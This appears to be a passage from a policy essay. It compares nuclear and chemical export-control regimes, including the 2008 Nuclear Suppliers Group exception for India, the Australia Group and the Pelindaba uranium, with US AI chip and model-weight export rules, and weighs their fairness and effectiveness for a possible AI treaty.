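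In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India. Its *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) lets members sell to India's civilian facilities if these are under IAEA safeguards. It lists steps India had taken voluntarily, such as separating civilian sites from military ones, tightening its export controls and continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests. India's foreign minister welcomed the decision in *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008).

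Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". He argues that voluntary promises aren't equivalent to the legal duties of treaty members, and that India had a history of breaking its peaceful-use agreements. Singh, however, claims that India violated no international agreement in 1974 or 1998.

Kimball also worries that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Suppose a country mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year and its power stations need 450, leaving 50 for weapons. If it imports 300 tonnes for the power stations, it can use up to 350 of its own for weapons, even though every imported tonne goes to an inspected site. In much the same way, a state that rents a foreign AI model for its civil service can move its own chips to military work, even if the foreign model never leaves a sealed facility.

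It is also unclear what would happen if India held another nuclear test. According to Pacific Forum (2019), the suppliers would meet and decide by consensus whether to stop cooperating, so a single friendly government could block a joint cut-off. Kimball still expects most suppliers to end their trade, and Japan said at the time that this would be "the logical consequence".

India's record as an exporter is relevant to the danger, so the exception had some basis. But the exception names India, and Pakistan and Israel, which also never joined the treaty, got no list of conditions they could meet to qualify. Strategy mattered as well as safety. A Brookings article describes a wish in Washington, played down officially, to use India as a counterweight to China. In an interview with Gwertzman about the planned deal, Talbott predicted that other countries would want exceptions too.

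The decision also caused resentment inside the group. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that members adopted it by consensus, but WILPF (2008), a women's peace organisation, says the United States put heavy pressure on six governments that had objected. India did not become a full member. The group's chair consults India about the guidelines, but India has no part in the decisions. India applied to join in 2016, and China, a member, has resisted admitting a state outside the treaty.

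An AI treaty could avoid much of the charge of discrimination by stating general conditions instead of naming countries. For example, it could let any state hold covered weights if its data centre withstood a set series of mock attacks. An unfriendly government would then know what it had to do to qualify, and would face the same test as a friendly one.

### The Australia Group

The Australia Group does a similar job for materials that could go into chemical or biological weapons. Australia set it up in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with materials bought from foreign companies. The group now includes 42 countries and the European Union. Members keep common lists of chemicals, organisms and equipment that their exporters need a licence to sell. Each government decides whether to allow a sale and tells the others when it refuses one.

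Several non-members, Iran among the most persistent, object that the treaties banning these weapons promise all parties access to materials for peaceful purposes. A state that has renounced chemical weapons and accepted inspections may still face purchasing restrictions set by a group it doesn't belong to. Members reply that the same treaties forbid them to help anyone make such weapons, and that they can't comply without checking who is buying.

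This group does better on all three questions. A licence depends on who the buyer is and what it will probably do with the material. Entry is possible in practice, since India, long a critic of such groups, joined in 2018. Reciprocity is the biggest difference from the nuclear case, because the treaties ban the weapons for everyone. Members restrict exports that could help others make weapons the members themselves have given up. The leading AI states would find this argument much harder to make, because they intend to keep the models they would stop others from holding.

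### Uranium at Pelindaba

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It kept the highly enriched uranium, much of it at Pelindaba, a research site near Pretoria. By outside estimates, the stock is around 200 kilograms, enough for about eight bombs at 25 kilograms each.

In November 2007, four armed men got through Pelindaba's electrified fence, reached the emergency control centre and shot an employee, who survived. A second group exchanged fire with guards on another side of the site the same night. Both groups escaped without reaching the uranium, and nobody has shown that they were after it.

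American officials saw the attack as a warning. The Obama administration later asked South Africa to give up the uranium or dilute it into reactor fuel, as other states had done under American removal programmes. South Africa treated the break-in as a burglary, said its security was adequate, and refused.

South Africa pointed out that the treaty lets a state without nuclear weapons own such uranium for peaceful purposes if inspectors can check it, and said it might need the material for medical isotopes and research. Its diplomats also objected that states with huge military stocks were focusing on small civilian ones.

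The medical reason has become weaker, because South Africa has converted its research reactor to low-enriched fuel and can make isotopes without weapon-grade material. The legal reason is sound, but the owner's rights don't affect whether a theft succeeds. That depends on the fence, the guards and the staff. IAEA inspections are meant to catch a government that diverts material to weapons, and they do little to stop a gang from breaking in.

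The objection about double standards is harder to dismiss. South Africa had given up its bombs, while the United States, which made the request, had thousands. South Africa would have found it much harder to refuse on principle if every state had been asked to remove weapon-grade uranium from civilian sites, with the same inspections in the United States. It might still have refused, because the uranium also gives it some standing in nuclear diplomacy. A state that had trained its own frontier model could refuse to hand over the weights for both reasons, and it would lose even more standing by agreeing.

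### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States came close to applying a two-tier regime to model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which covered AI chips and the weights of closed models. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) calls the model controls the first of their kind.

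The framework sorted countries into three groups. The numbers below come from Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* and Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. Chips are counted as Nvidia H100s or their equivalent.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States, 17 close allies and Taiwan | Few restrictions |
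| Middle | About 120 countries | Up to 1,700 chips per buyer without a licence; 50,000 per country for unverified buyers, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement; up to 320,000 for a buyer that met strict security rules |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | None |

Exporting closed weights required a licence if training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, though companies based in the top group were exempt. A linked rule extended the control to some weights that foreigners trained with American technology. The control didn't apply to closed models weaker than the best open one.

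The chip limits were looser than they look, because a middle-group country could have trained a model at the weight threshold of 10²⁶ operations by putting its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s into one cluster. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if training used 40% of that, the cluster would have reached the threshold in about 58 days. A newer developer with only the licence-free allowance of 1,700 chips would have needed nearly five years, which is too long to be practical.

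The security conditions made the framework an early form of obligation to secure model weights. A company in the middle group could get far more chips if it protected its data centres well enough, so the conditions offered access as well as imposing a burden. BIS (2025) allowed 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for some of the data centre conditions. A year is long enough to reach the lower security levels, but not to complete the parts of SL5 that are slow to implement.

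The grouping was hard to justify on security grounds. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, complained that it put Israel and Yemen in the same group, Finance News Network reported. The European Commission objected on the day of publication that the grouping divided the EU. France and Germany were in the top group and Poland and Portugal in the middle one, even though goods and services move freely among all four. Governments in the middle group could raise their chip limit by signing an agreement, but they had no clear standard to meet for moving to the top group.

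Some of the duties placed on the favoured companies made things worse for everyone else. A large cloud company with global approval had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top group's countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. This reduced the risk of theft in poorly protected places, but it also guaranteed that most of the industry would stay where it already was.

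In May 2025, days before most of the framework's rules would have applied, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce them. The Commerce Department called the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that the administration wanted to negotiate with one country at a time, and that Nvidia and AMD announced large Saudi deals within hours. Because the framework never took effect in practice, nobody can tell from experience whether it would have protected weights or, as seven Republican senators warned, driven buyers to cheaper Chinese products.

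### What replaced the framework

The formal repeal took another 18 months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule rescinded the framework on 19 November 2026 and removed the control on model weights. Washington can still restrict a particular model by order, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

In the meantime, access depended more on bargaining. In January 2026 the United States began to review sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A draft rule that became public in March would have required the largest foreign buyers to invest in American data centres. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* says that the government soon withdrew the draft,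 but that licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly included similar terms, requiring a dollar of investment in America for every dollar spent at home. This condition roughly doubles what a buyer must spend and doesn't make any data centre safer.

The November rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. Suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. By the arithmetic above, that many chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies far below the scale of frontier training.

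Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because the rule treats these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that shipments to about 40 other countries already needed them. The risk of smuggling is more relevant to the danger than friendship with the United States, so this distinction is easier to defend than the old middle group. But companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five countries if they report their activities, so a Malaysian company with excellent controls needs a licence when an American company in Malaysia doesn't.

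Entry is also uneven. The United Arab Emirates has an exception for certain companies that Washington has approved in advance. Companies that design advanced chips can become "authorized" only if their headquarters are in a listed country, and Holland & Knight notes that Israel is not listed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a procedure for adding more countries to the licence requirement. Foreign governments would have a better reason to improve their controls if they also knew what would get their countries removed from it.

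They also can't be sure whom they have to satisfy. BIS announced the rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

### Votes at the United Nations and current positions

China has turned the complaint about exclusive groups into a campaign at the UN. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, which urged states not to keep trade restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. Over 50 states voted against it, including the United States and most of Europe. Many of these states belong to supplier groups and saw the resolution as an attack on those groups.

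The UN General Assembly has found AI easier to agree on. In 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on capacity building, both without a vote, probably because neither obliges anyone to share chips or weights.

In its 2023 governance initiative, China claims that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to obstruct others. In their unofficial report, Zeng and colleagues criticise "export controls and technological blockades". They argue that such controls haven't really stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. China's own practice is less consistent, since it is one of the five nuclear-weapon states and has helped keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

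India has stressed access more than rights. It made wider sharing of computing power and data a theme of the international AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The old framework put India in the middle group, so it has a direct interest in how any new one groups countries. Its nuclear history suggests that it might settle for an exception for itself, which would leave less-resourced states without their most influential ally.

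Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count of cloud regions that offer AI processors, in which the United States and China together host 49 and the rest of the world hosts 52. He thinks a lawful alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud, would keep more people away from smuggled chips and unsupervised services, but admits that those who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere. The proposal would help a ministry that needs a model for its tax office, but wouldn't satisfy a government that objects to depending on other countries.

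### A weight duty that is equal on paper

A uniform obligation to protect covered weights to SL5 names no countries, but it could still divide states into two tiers if only a few can comply.

Courts have dealt with the same problem in employment. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for jobs that didn't need one. The requirement applied to everyone, but it excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. Whatever its intentions, the company had to show that the requirement was related to the job.

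By this standard, a strict duty to secure weights is acceptable if the danger requires it. The ability to keep thieves out is a highly relevant criterion, much more so than a test date or an alliance. But a treaty that required SL5 for models that only needed SL3 would resemble the unnecessary diploma. So would one that insisted on clearance by the state's own intelligence service when a foreign or joint vetting team would suffice.

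The start date of a security duty matters as much as the standard it sets. The SL5 duty in the earlier example, which starts in 2028, would exclude developers that hadn't begun preparing by 2025, much as the 1967 cut-off excluded states, but only until they finished building. A state that could never buy protected chips would be excluded permanently.

| Version of the duty | Relevance | Entry | Reciprocity |
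|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 for every holder from 2028, with no help | Strong | Rich states that started early | The holders bear the cost, but have few competitors |
| The same standard, with funding and shared hosting | Strong | Any state whose project passes published conditions | The holders also pay towards other states' security |
| Only named states may hold covered weights | Weak | Only if the named states agree | Depends entirely on what they promise |

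An equal duty is most likely to disappoint on reciprocity. Incumbents would have to guard their own weights, but they already have a commercial reason to do so, so less-resourced states wouldn't see it as much of a concession. The leading states would give up more if they accepted foreign inspectors in their own companies' data centres, guaranteed access to their models, or promised not to steal weights from holders that meet the standard. A promise not to steal would reduce the danger directly, since the leading states' intelligence services are part of the reason for SL5. But nobody could verify that promise, and a state that relaxed its security because of it would be taking a large risk.

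Belfield's plan to reserve advanced chips for countries certified by an international agency is the closest AI equivalent of the nuclear treaty. It compares well with the treaty, since the condition is relevant and no country is excluded because of its history. Its fairness would depend on the agency. If the leading states controlled the agency, or if certification required security that poorer states couldn't afford, the chips would go to much the same countries as under the American framework.

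### Whether unequal regimes work

Defenders of the nuclear regime can point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Almost every state has joined the treaty despite its unequal terms, and South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons to do so.

It's hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. States that never wanted a bomb were the quickest to renounce one, so the treaty's long list of members is weak evidence of its effect. American military protection gave Japan, South Korea and West Germany another reason not to build one, as Singh's own account of the nuclear umbrella implies. Supplier controls have clearer effects, because they work whether or not the buyer agrees. India wanted the 2008 exception partly because it was short of uranium, though the shortage hadn't stopped it from building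 weapons.

The effect of resentment on the regime is equally hard to isolate. Singh says the treaty's permanent extension in 1995 left India no choice but to arm openly, but he gives equal weight to China and Pakistan, and India had kept its nuclear option open since the 1960s. Pelindaba is better evidence, because South Africa kept the uranium even though it would have lost little in practical terms by giving it up and the United States was offering to help. Resentment probably doesn't often make a state build a bomb, but it does make governments refuse smaller requests that would have made everyone safer.

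For model weights, the balance depends on what an excluded state would do next. Take a state that would have a 2% yearly risk of theft if the treaty admitted it and helped it reach full security. If the treaty excludes it, there is a chance d that it gets an equally dangerous model anyway and guards it badly, with a 30% yearly risk. Exclusion gives the lower risk only if

d × 30% < 2%, so d < 6.7%.

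If the help would only bring the state's risk down to 10%, exclusion is safer as long as d is below 33%.

Most less-resourced states have almost no chance of training a frontier model in the next few years, so excluding them would lower the risk of theft, even if it was unfair. But a 7% chance of going ahead alone seems low for a country like India. The safety case for exclusion is therefore weakest for the states most able to defy it. A treaty designed only for safety would give those states the best terms and the rest nothing, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did in 2008.

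This calculation leaves out some of what the excluded majority could do. Supplier states control AI more tightly than they ever controlled nuclear technology. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, compared with one to three at many steps in making AI chips. But that control doesn't extend to stolen weights. If a thief ran a stolen model abroad, investigators would need the local government to find the data centre and shut it down, and a government excluded from the treaty would have little reason to act quickly.
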